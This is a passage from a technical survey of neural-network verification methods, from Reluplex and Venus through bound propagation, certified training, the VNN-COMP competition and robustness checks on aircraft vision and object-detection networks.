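Katz and colleagues at Stanford developed Reluplex independently of Lomuscio and Maganti. It uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which here combines a search through logical cases with an arithmetic solver. Reluplex starts with a guess at all the values, which may be inconsistent, and repairs one conflict at a time.

Their own illustration uses the same two-unit network. They ask whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. It raises y to 0.5, and then h₁ to 0.5 to match. The sum going into the first unit must then also be 0.5, so x must be 0.5. This makes the sum going into the second unit −0.5, which is consistent with h₂ = 0, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting either unit into on and off cases. In their experiments, it split a unit only after repairing it five times.

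Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. In 11 hours, it also found a case where one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table the networks were meant to replace.

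Reluplex answered all eight of a set of simpler questions about these networks, while Gurobi answered three and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. However, Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi two switches for each unit. Lomuscio and Maganti argue that their version, which uses one switch per unit, is considerably more efficient, but they couldn't compare the two methods properly because some of the data from the Reluplex experiments was not yet public.

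### Venus and dependencies between units

The lab's next step was to reduce the number of branches. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) look for pairs of units where the state of one forces the state of the other. In the two-unit example, h₁ and h₂ are never both strictly positive, because x and −x can't both be positive. A verifier could add the constraint d₁ + d₂ ≥ 1, which means that at least one unit is off, and skip the branch where both are on. This would exclude no inputs, because the only input in that branch, x = 0, also appears in the others.

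There are also dependencies between layers. Suppose a unit in the second layer computes ReLU(a − b), where a and b are the outputs of two units in the first. If the unit that produces b is off, then b is 0 and the second-layer unit's input is a, which can't be negative, so the second-layer unit must be on. Each dependency rules out a quarter of the on/off patterns, though two dependencies may rule out some of the same ones.

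Their tool, Venus, looks for dependencies while the solver is running, because more of them appear once the solver has fixed some of the units. These checks take time, and Venus was fastest when it made them at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities. Venus can also halve the range of an input and treat each half as a separate problem. This works well for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but not for the 784 pixels of a small picture.

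Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three other complete tools. NSVerify is the lab's earlier tool, based on the plain MILP encoding. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and Neurify combines approximate bounds with splitting. The table gives the number of questions each tool answered, with limits of an hour per question and 24 hours per set:

| Tool | Handwritten digits (100 questions) | Photographs of objects (100) | ACAS Xu (172) |
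|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 100 | 6 |
| Neurify | 65 | 76 | 167 |
| Marabou | 0 | 0 | 156 |

The digit network had 1,024 ReLU units and the object network had 2,048. Plain MILP did well on both, while Marabou made no progress on either, but the results were reversed on ACAS Xu. Neither MILP nor SMT was better in every case, and the number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of units.

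Venus was 4.5 times as fast as NSVerify on the digits and 8 times as fast on the objects. Botoeva and colleagues also report that it was 21 times as fast as Neurify on the digits, but this is misleading because almost all of Neurify's total time comes from 35 questions on which it ran out of memory, each of which they counted as an hour. On the digit questions that all three programs answered, Neurify took 7 seconds and Venus took 573.

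It is also unclear how much of Venus's success is due to its dependency analysis. The team switched it off for ACAS Xu. On the digits, adding it to the plain encoding cut the time by about a third for questions that every version of Venus could answer. But that version left two questions unanswered that Venus could answer with a tighter encoding of each unit's constraints.

In Venus, Gurobi chooses which unit to branch on. Its successor, Venus2, makes some of these choices itself. In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) have it choose the unit that the most other units depend on. Fixing that unit also fixes its dependents, so none of them needs a switch any more.

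In their tests, Venus2 answered all 336 questions about digit networks and ACAS Xu, in an average of 97 seconds. The best rival, Nnenum, answered 293 and averaged 237 seconds, and the original Venus answered 275. The difference was greatest on the hardest set, 25 questions about a digit network with six layers of 256 units. Venus2 answered all 25, Nnenum 6 and Venus 3. Venus2 still answered 18 when it picked units at random, so dividing up the problem accounted for much of the improvement, and choosing the right units accounted for the rest. The extra work can waste time on easier questions. Nnenum averaged 1.8 seconds on ACAS Xu, compared with 11.3 for Venus2.

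Exact methods still struggle with some quite small networks. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) used a full MILP encoding to check the local robustness of a digit-recognition network with only 500 units, allowing up to 10,000 seconds per image. The encoding verified 40 per cent of the images, and a recent version of Marabou verified 28 per cent. Attacks showed that the network could be robust for at most 90 per cent, so the full encoding left about half the images undecided.

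By contrast, a verifier easily handled a network with more than 100,000 units, because its developers had trained it to be easy to verify. As a result, the network classified only 29 per cent of images correctly. For networks without such training, Liao and colleagues had more success by first running a fast verifier based on approximate bounds, then using MILP on the remaining images, with switches for only the few units that mattered most. On the six difficult networks they tested, this left between 8 and 15 per cent of images undecided.

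## Faster verification by bounding a network's outputs

Verifiers that can handle large networks usually use bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's values layer by layer, instead of working out exactly what the network can output. If the limits on the output guarantee the specification, the verifier can stop without considering which units are on or off.

### Intervals

The cheapest method gives each unit a lowest and a highest possible value. To find the highest sum that could go into a unit, it takes the highest value of every incoming number with a positive weight and the lowest value of every one with a negative weight. If l and u are the previous layer's lowest and highest values, W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weights, and b stands for the constants, then

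highest sum = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

lowest sum = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

The ReLU then sets any negative bound to 0. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) estimates that computing the bounds takes about as much computation as four runs of the network, or two with a rearranged formula.

In the two-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 1. Interval propagation finds that each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This upper bound is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

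### Lines

Symbolic bounds keep track of that dependence by writing each limit as a formula in the network's inputs. Suppose the sum s going into a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Between those two points, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the ends:

ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l).

In the two-unit network, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out and the total is 1. This proves that y is at most 1, and therefore at most 1.5.

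The ReLU also needs a line below it. Any line ReLU(s) ≥ a × s with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid, but some slopes give tighter limits than others. Suppose the network subtracted the second unit's output from the first instead of adding them. Its output would then be x, with a maximum of 1. The lines give an upper limit of (x + 1)/2 + ax, which is at most 1 + a. A slope of 0 therefore gives the true maximum of 1, while slopes of 0.5 and 1 give 1.5 and 2.

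### How splitting restores completeness

A range that is too wide never leads to a false proof, but it can leave a true specification unproved. For example, the subtracting network's output is at most 1.2, but a verifier using a slope of a half can't prove it.

The verifier can settle the question by splitting it into two cases. If x is at least 0, the first unit is on and the second is off, so the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit is off and the second is on, so the output is again x, which is at most 0. Neither case needs an approximate line. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, its limits are exact, so a verifier that keeps splitting is complete for ReLU networks. It uses the same branch and bound method as MILP solvers, and relies mainly on bound propagation in each branch.

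### VeriNet

The lab's VeriNet combines symbolic bounds with splitting. It grew out of a master's thesis that Lomuscio supervised at Imperial, Henriksen's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2019). In a paper with the same title, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) describe how it checks a network's local robustness around a picture:

1. **Compute the bounds.** VeriNet keeps one formula for each unit, which assumes that every earlier unit sits on its lower line. It also records how much each earlier unit could change the result by sitting on its upper line instead. In the two-unit network the lower lines, x/2 and −x/2, cancel out. Each unit has a gap of a half between its lines, so y is between 0 and 1.
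2. **Look for a possible failure.** For each wrong label, VeriNet asks a linear solver whether the bounds allow any permitted picture to score at least as high for that label as for the right one. The solver needs no variables for the hidden units, which keeps the problem small. If the answer is no for every wrong label, the network is robust around that picture.
3. **Search for a real one.** Otherwise the solver returns a picture that might fool the network, and VeriNet runs the network on it. Because the bounds are loose, this is often a false alarm. VeriNet then adjusts the picture step by step to reduce the right label's lead, staying within the permitted distance. If the network makes a mistake, VeriNet has a counterexample.
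4. **Split a unit.** If the search fails, VeriNet picks the unit whose gap does most to loosen the bounds on the labels' scores. It then repeats the process with that unit on and with it off.

In step 4, a gap that lowers the limit on the right label's score counts once for every wrong label not yet ruled out, because closing the gap helps to rule out all of them.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet mainly with Neurify, which splits units layer by layer. On digit networks with 48 to 1,024 units, VeriNet found every counterexample in under a second, while Neurify sometimes ran for an hour without finding one. VeriNet needed to split units for only one of these counterexamples, so nearly all the gain came from the search in step 3. When the network was robust and VeriNet had to split units, it was usually about ten times as fast as Neurify.

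They also tried VeriNet on a network with 56,384 units that classifies small colour photographs with 85.6 per cent accuracy. As far as they knew, no complete method had verified such a large network before. They tested 50 photographs, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

| Largest change in brightness | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
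| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

The brightness changes that VeriNet could prove harmless are too small to appear in an ordinary image file, which stores brightness in whole steps. It never proved robustness to changes of a full step.

VeriNet also handles networks whose units use smooth S-shaped functions instead of the ReLU. For these networks it is sound but not complete, because splitting a curve never produces exactly straight pieces.

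### DeepSplit

The choice of unit to split can make an enormous difference to the number of branches. VeriNet considers only the direct effect of closing a unit's own gap. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio add an indirect effect. Closing one gap narrows the range of sums going into later units, and the lines for those units then fit more tightly too. The new score is

score of a unit = direct effect + total of (share × score) over all later units,

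where "share" is an estimate of how much of the later unit's gap the split would remove. Suppose the sum going into a later unit could be as high as 4, and the earlier unit's gap accounts for 2 of that. Lowering the limit by 4 would guarantee that the later unit is off and close its gap completely, so a reduction of 2 gets a share of a half. DeepSplit calculates the scores backwards from the last hidden layer, where there are no later units to affect.

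DeepSplit has two other improvements. It computes bounds in a second way, by substituting formulas backwards through the network, and keeps the tighter limits. It also describes each split to the linear solver more precisely. Henriksen and Lomuscio switched off each improvement in turn on a digit network with two hidden layers:

| Version | Questions answered | Time (seconds) | Average number of branches |
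|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepSplit | 75 | 32 | 8,643 |
| Without indirect effects | 75 | 430 | 174,040 |
| Without the backward bounds | 72 | 5,568 | 1,470,569 |
| With the older description of splits | 75 | 185 | 82,966 |

The new splitting rule made DeepSplit nearly 14 times as fast, but the backward bounds mattered far more.

Henriksen and Lomuscio report that DeepSplit was 90 times as fast as VeriNet on a set of digit networks, though it didn't resolve many more cases than its rivals. It proved 109 cases robust, while Nnenum, the next best on this measure, proved 107. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, DeepSplit proved 240 cases robust and ERAN proved 251, but ERAN was much slower and found only 3 counterexamples to DeepSplit's 42.

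### Semidefinite relaxations

Drawing separate lines for each unit ignores some of the constraints between units. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2. Intervals give a limit of 4. The upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which gives a limit of 3.

Semidefinite relaxations, which Lomuscio's lab has also worked on, can give tighter bounds. If s is the sum going into a unit and h is its output, the ReLU is equivalent to three conditions, h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h × (h − s) = 0. The last means that h is either 0 or s. Because a linear solver can't handle products of two unknowns, the semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new unknown. It then requires that the square of any weighted sum of the original values, calculated from these new unknowns, is never negative.

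In the example, the product conditions for the two units combine to give

(h₁ + h₂ − x₁)² + (h₁ − h₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

Since neither square on the left can be negative, h₁ + h₂ − x₁ is at most √2. The limit on the output is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is much closer to the true maximum.

The drawback is that tighter bounds generally take more computation, as De Palma and colleagues note. The basic method needs a table of products with a row and a column for every input and every unit, so doubling the network's size quadruples the table's. For the network with 56,384 units that VeriNet checked, the table would have more than three billion entries.

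### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also make verification easier by training the network differently. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches near each training picture for a version that the network gets wrong, and training reduces the loss on that version. The resulting networks resist attacks well but remain hard to verify. Developers can instead calculate the loss from the worst outputs that interval bounds allow, whether or not those outputs can really occur. This makes networks easy to verify but less accurate.

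De Palma and colleagues, who include Lomuscio, mix the two:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the attacked picture) + α × (loss from the bounds).

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack's loss, which may be too low because the attack can miss the worst picture, and the bounds' loss, which may be too high because the bounds allow for impossible outputs. If the attack gives 0.5, the bounds give 4.5 and α is 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.9. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if raising α from 0 to 1 moves it continuously from the attack's loss up to the bounds' loss. They also tested two other expressive losses and got broadly similar results. One mixes the network's scores, and the other mixes the logarithms of the losses.

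The table compares the mixed loss with training on interval bounds alone. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test pictures that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

| Pictures and permitted change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | mixed, α = 0.004 | 80.1% | 63.2% |
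| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | bounds only | 68.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | mixed, α = 0.5 | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | bounds only | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | mixed, α = 0.01 | 37.6% | 26.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | bounds only | 25.4% | 19.9% |

The mixed loss does better on both measures in all three settings, but robustness still reduces accuracy. The photograph network that VeriNet checked was 85.6 per cent accurate, but VeriNet couldn't prove it robust to a change of 1/255 around any of the 50 pictures. A network trained with the mixed loss is 80 per cent accurate on unaltered pictures, and a verifier can prove it robust to a change of 2/255 for most of the test pictures. This comparison is rough because the networks and verifiers also differ. When trained to withstand a change of 8/255, the network mislabels almost half of the unaltered pictures.

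These figures may slightly overstate performance, because De Palma and colleagues chose settings such as α using the same images they report results on. They say this seems to be standard practice in the field. In a separate experiment with held-out images, they found that the loss closest to the true worst case didn't always produce the best network, which counts against a common assumption in earlier work.

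### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools at an annual competition called VNN-COMP. In the first one, the lab's tools VeriNet and Venus each finished in the top three in at least one category, according to Henriksen and Lomuscio.

No Imperial tool appears in the final rankings in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) or *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition still has links to the lab. Elena Botoeva, who led the work on Venus and is now at the University of Kent, entered a new tool called Bright in 2026, and Lomuscio's company, Safe Intelligence, helped pay for the computing.

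A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 main sets of questions gets 100. The leading tools in 2026 were:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Correct answers (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2 | 2,279 | 3,108 |
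| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,726 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,150 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,056 | 1,776 |
| Bright | did not enter | 7 | 1,001 | 2,048 |

The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Like VeriNet, it combines symbolic bounds with splitting, but it runs on graphics processors, which can work on many branches at once. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and accounts for splits as it propagates the bounds. For smaller networks it still uses integer programming. Members of the team have also tried adding constraints that rule out impossible combinations, much as Venus does. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, found that integer-programming solvers were too slow to generate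 these constraints for large networks, so they derive them from the branching itself. Others are working on the order in which to explore branches. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, first explore those most likely to contain a counterexample.

Vibecheck came a close second, although its code was only a few months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Bugs in a verifier's code can cause false results even when its method is sound.

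Results from the 2026 competition also suggest that simple methods find most of the counterexamples and that splitting matters mainly for proofs. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then computes symbolic bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference.

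One set of questions in 2026, proposed by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, used six networks trained with De Palma and colleagues' mixed loss. Kaulen had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and it ran out of time on 5 per cent of them overall. It ran out of time most often on a wide CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 85.4 per cent, tested for a change of 2/255. The verifier proved this network robust on 60.3 per cent of the pictures and ran out of time on another 14.3 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. A narrower network had a higher certified accuracy, 66.0 per cent, but its true robust accuracy is at most 72.6 per cent, so nobody yet knows which of the two is more robust.

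## Verifying vision systems for aircraft and object detection

The local robustness questions so far have let each pixel change independently within a small limit, but most real disturbances don't work this way. If a camera tilts slightly, pixels at the edge of a white runway marking may go from almost black to almost white, while pixels in the middle of the marking stay the same. A limit wide enough to include the tilted picture would also include many pictures of meaningless noise. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

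The alternative is to describe the disturbance with a few numbers, such as the angle of tilt, and let only those numbers vary.

### From disturbances to sets of pictures

Lighting is the easiest case. A change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, and a change in contrast multiplies every pixel by the same amount. Either way, each pixel is a linear function of one unknown number, which the verifier can treat as the network's only input. Motion blur can work in the same way. If t runs from 0 (no blur) to 1 (full blur), then

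new pixel = (1 − t) × old pixel + t × average of its neighbours along a line.

Rotation is harder because it isn't linear. To find a pixel's value in the rotated picture, a program traces the pixel back to its position in the original. That position usually falls between four pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of their values. As the angle changes, the position moves across light and dark areas, and the value can rise and fall several times.

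Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, deal with rotation, scaling, shearing (slanting the picture) and translation by trapping each pixel's value between straight lines. They find a lower line as follows:

1. **Fit a line.** The program computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits a line close below those values. The line may still be too high between the samples.
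2. **Limit the error.** The program calculates the fastest rate at which the error can change. Suppose the line is too high by 0.01 at one angle and by 0.03 at another 0.2° away, and the error changes by at most 0.5 per degree. Between those angles, the line is too high by at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.
3. **Refine or shift.** If that limit is too rough, the program halves the interval and tries again. Otherwise it lowers the line by the limit, which makes it a sound bound.

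Durand and Gariel work at Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, and their co-authors are at Lomuscio's company, Safe Intelligence. Together they extended the method to a camera that moves in three dimensions while looking at a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. They assume nothing comes between the camera and the surface.

They could prove few of the networks robust to much camera movement. When the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, they proved a digit network robust for 76 per cent of images. This fell to 25 per cent at 5° and to zero at 10°. They did not prove any traffic-sign network robust for any image, although the verifier ran out of time on 178 of those questions. A network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible was provably robust for 16 per cent of images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent when it could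 rotate by 1°. This network had not been trained to be robust, so better training might help.

### Two Boeing networks

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, used Venus to check two networks that Boeing had developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The first sorts photographs of obstacles into vehicles and people, and reports anything else as a novel object. It has about 100,000 units and takes colour pictures of 255 by 255 pixels. At first, Venus ran out of memory or time before it had finished writing out the integer program. Each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a few units in the layer before, and the team used this to fix the problem.

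The property was ordinary local robustness, and Venus had two hours for each of 20 pictures:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust (average time) | Counterexample found (average time) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (42 minutes) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 (45 minutes) | 2 (81 minutes) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (70 minutes) | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. These proofs, like VeriNet's, would then cover only changes too small for such a file to record.

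The second network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It takes eight numbers, which give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and estimates the probability that they will collide. If the probability is above 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing and goes around. The specification was that small changes to the eight numbers should never move the probability across 0.75. Venus can't handle the S-shaped function that produces the probability, so the team checked the function's input against ln 3 (about 1.1), the value that gives a probability of 0.75.

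This network has only 256 hidden units, and Venus took less than a second to check each case. All 50 safe situations were robust to the largest change tested. Of 50 situations that led to a collision, 48 were robust to changes of up to 0.5, and 45 to changes of up to 1.5.

Some of the failures may not be mistakes. If the other vehicle slows down, it may no longer hit the aircraft, so the network should change its answer. When the team varied one input at a time, the other vehicle's speed caused three failures, while each of the other inputs caused one. A better specification would have to define which input changes should not affect the answer.

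### Key points on a runway

A later Boeing system estimates an aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from a photograph taken during landing. A network finds 16 key points on the runway, such as its corners and the corners of its painted markings. It produces a map for each point, and the system picks the pixel with the highest value. The system then uses geometry to calculate the pose from these pixels and the points' known positions on the ground.

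Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, checked whether a disturbance could move any of the 16 points by even one pixel. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million weights, and its input is a grey picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Venus had up to three hours for each question, and the team tested 20 pictures:

| Disturbance | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
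|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The network was robust to a brightness change of 0.05 in most pictures, but Venus couldn't prove it robust to noise fifty times smaller for any picture. A brightness change is described by a single number, while noise can change each of the 12,544 pixels separately. When noise of up to 0.01 was limited to tiny patches around the key points, the network was robust for every picture, but with patches of size 64 it was robust for none.

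One pixel in the small picture is about as wide as 36 pixels in the original photograph, so a one-pixel shift could affect the pose. However, the proofs and counterexamples are about the key points, and the team didn't calculate the resulting error in the pose.

### Measuring whether a box is right

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU):

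IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that they cover.

Suppose the true box is a square with sides of 10 units, and the detector draws a square of the same size 2 units too far to the right. The overlap is 8 × 10 = 80, and the two squares together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120. The IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. A common rule is that a box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

To verify a detector, one needs the lowest IoU that a disturbance could cause. Suppose a verifier has established that the predicted box has the right height and vertical position, that its centre is between 3 and 7 from left to right, and that its width is between 8 and 12. The answer depends on which of these facts the method keeps:

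| What the method keeps track of | Worst case it allows | Lowest IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each area | overlap of 40, total area of 220 | 0.18 |
| Range of each edge | box from 3 to 7 | 0.40 |
| Range of the centre and the width | box from −1 to 7 | 0.64 |

The left edge can be anywhere from −3 to 3, and the right edge anywhere from 7 to 13. A method that uses only these ranges has to allow for a box from 3 to 7, which is 4 wide, even though the true width is never below 8. Only the third method can prove that the IoU stays above 0.5.

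*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents the second method, IBP IoU, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Given a range for each edge of a box, it finds the exact lowest and highest IoU. On runway pictures with noise of 0.0004, it proved 97 per cent of boxes correct, while the first method proved 25 per cent. However, the networks had only a few layers and produced a single box directly, so they were much simpler than most detectors.

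Cohen and colleagues also considered a landing system in which a detector finds the runway and a second network then finds key points. Their detector withstood noise of 0.0002 on every picture, but Boeing's key-point network had been proved robust only to 0.00000001, so the combined system could be guaranteed robust only to that lower level.

### IoUCert

Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, apply the third method to more realistic detectors. These start from a large set of anchor boxes with fixed positions and sizes. For each anchor, the network produces offsets, which adjust the box's centre, width and height, and scores for how likely it is to contain each kind of object. IoUCert, which researchers at Safe Intelligence and Imperial built on top of Venus, works as follows:

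1. **Bound the offsets.** Venus uses bound propagation to find the range of every offset and score under the disturbance.
2. **Change coordinates.** The formulas that turn offsets into boxes are curved. In YOLOv2, for example, a box's width is the anchor's width multiplied by e to the power of the offset. But each formula only ever rises as its offset rises, so the ends of the offset's range give the exact range of the width. With an anchor 10 wide and an offset between −0.22 and 0.18, the width is between about 8 and 12. IoUCert doesn't need to draw approximate lines around the curve.
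3. **Find the possible winners.** The detector outputs the box with the highest score, but the scores are now ranges. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could win, so IoUCert keeps both.
4. **Bound the IoU.** Brückner and colleagues prove that the lowest and highest IoU always occur at one of a fixed set of points. There are 13 candidates for the horizontal position and 13 for the vertical, so IoUCert checks at most 169 combinations for each box.
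5. **Decide or split.** If every possible winner has the right label, a high enough score and a high enough IoU, the detector is robust. If every one of them fails, it isn't. Otherwise Venus splits the problem and tries again, which makes the method complete as well as sound.

Brückner and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on 50 pictures each. The YOLOv2 detector finds everyday objects, and the others find runways. The table gives the number of pictures for which the detector was robust to a change in brightness:

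| Detector | Robust to 0.1 | Average time | Robust to 0.3 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 11.3 million weights | 40 | 731 s | 9 | 458 s |
| YOLOv2, simplified | 47 | 24 s | 28 | 39 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 pixels | 50 | 20 s | 50 | 56 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 pixels | 50 | 191 s | 42 | 381 s |

IoUCert settled all of these cases, so the detector does fail on the remaining pictures. The YOLOv3 detectors were even more robust to motion blur. With full-strength blur in one direction, the smaller one was robust on 45 pictures and the larger one on 49.

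This success may be due mainly to a change in the detectors, which made much more difference than the new IoU bounds. Detectors normally shrink a picture by keeping the largest value in each small group, but Brückner and colleagues had them take the average instead, which is linear. Without this change, the smaller YOLOv3 detector was hardly more accurate, but IoUCert could prove it robust to a brightness change of 0.3 for only 15 pictures, and ran out of time on 33. The new IoU bounds were more than 50 per cent tighter than the Airbus bounds, but IoUCert's total times were almost the same with either.

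IoUCert works only for pictures with one object. Real detectors must also handle several objects at once, and they use non-maximum suppression to discard duplicate boxes. Newer versions of YOLO have components, such as attention layers, that are still difficult to verify.

### A statistical guarantee for full-sized detectors

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, handle full-sized detectors, including YOLO11, together with non-maximum suppression. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a network of this size. They instead run the detector on randomly disturbed inputs, estimate the range of its outputs, and check what non-maximum suppression could do with any outputs in that range.

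With 37,000 samples, the method can establish with 98 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of disturbances would make an object disappear. Because it relies on random sampling, this guarantee is much weaker than those of IBP IoU and IoUCert, which cover every disturbance in the set. It also holds only for the assumed distribution of disturbances, which was uniform random noise in the main tests. Brückner and colleagues therefore describe the certificates as unsound. When Liu and colleagues tried a million random disturbances, between 98.6 and 100 per cent of the certified detections survived them all, depending on the model and the amount of noise.

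### Safe Intelligence and H²V

Safe Intelligence was founded in 2021, and Lomuscio is its chief technology officer. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that the company raised £4.15 million in seed funding for software that checks AI models and makes them more robust. According to Startups Magazine, the software works on neural networks and decision trees, with image or tabular data. The company also offers Spec27, a tool for testing AI applications and agents.

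Its method for large vision models, H²V, is designed for disturbances such as rotation and scaling (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025, *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*). H²V searches for the combination of angle, scale and similar settings that brings the network closest to a mistake. There are only a few of these settings to search over, however many weights the network has. An earlier tool, GeoRobust, uses a similar search, and *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* reports that it takes a few seconds on a standard image classifier.

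H²V first draws a Hilbert curve, a single line that winds through all the possible combinations, so that it has to search along only one dimension. It then runs the network at points on the line and measures the right label's lead over the others. To rule out a mistake between those points, it needs a limit on how fast the lead can change. With two varying numbers, the limit has the form

change in lead ≤ H × √(distance along the line).

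Suppose the lead is 0.4 at two points that are 0.04 apart. The point halfway between them is 0.02 from each. If H is 2, the lead there is at least 0.4 − 2 × √0.02, or about 0.12, so the label can't change. If H is 4, the lead could be as low as −0.17, so H²V has to test more points.

H²V has to estimate H as it runs. If it estimates 2 when the true value is 4, it could miss a mistake and wrongly report that the network is robust. Zhang and colleagues prove that H²V is sound under certain conditions, and use rules of thumb to reduce the risk when those conditions don't hold. They found no wrong results on a large set of problems from VNN-COMP and from SoundnessBench, a benchmark for catching unsound verifiers.

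Safe Intelligence says it has used H²V on image classifiers with up to 300 million weights, including vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models. AI Engineer's *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* repeats the company's figure and the caveat about soundness. The largest classifier is about 150 times the size of Boeing's key-point network, but Venus's proofs for that network don't depend on an estimate of H.

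## Verifying neural networks that act over time

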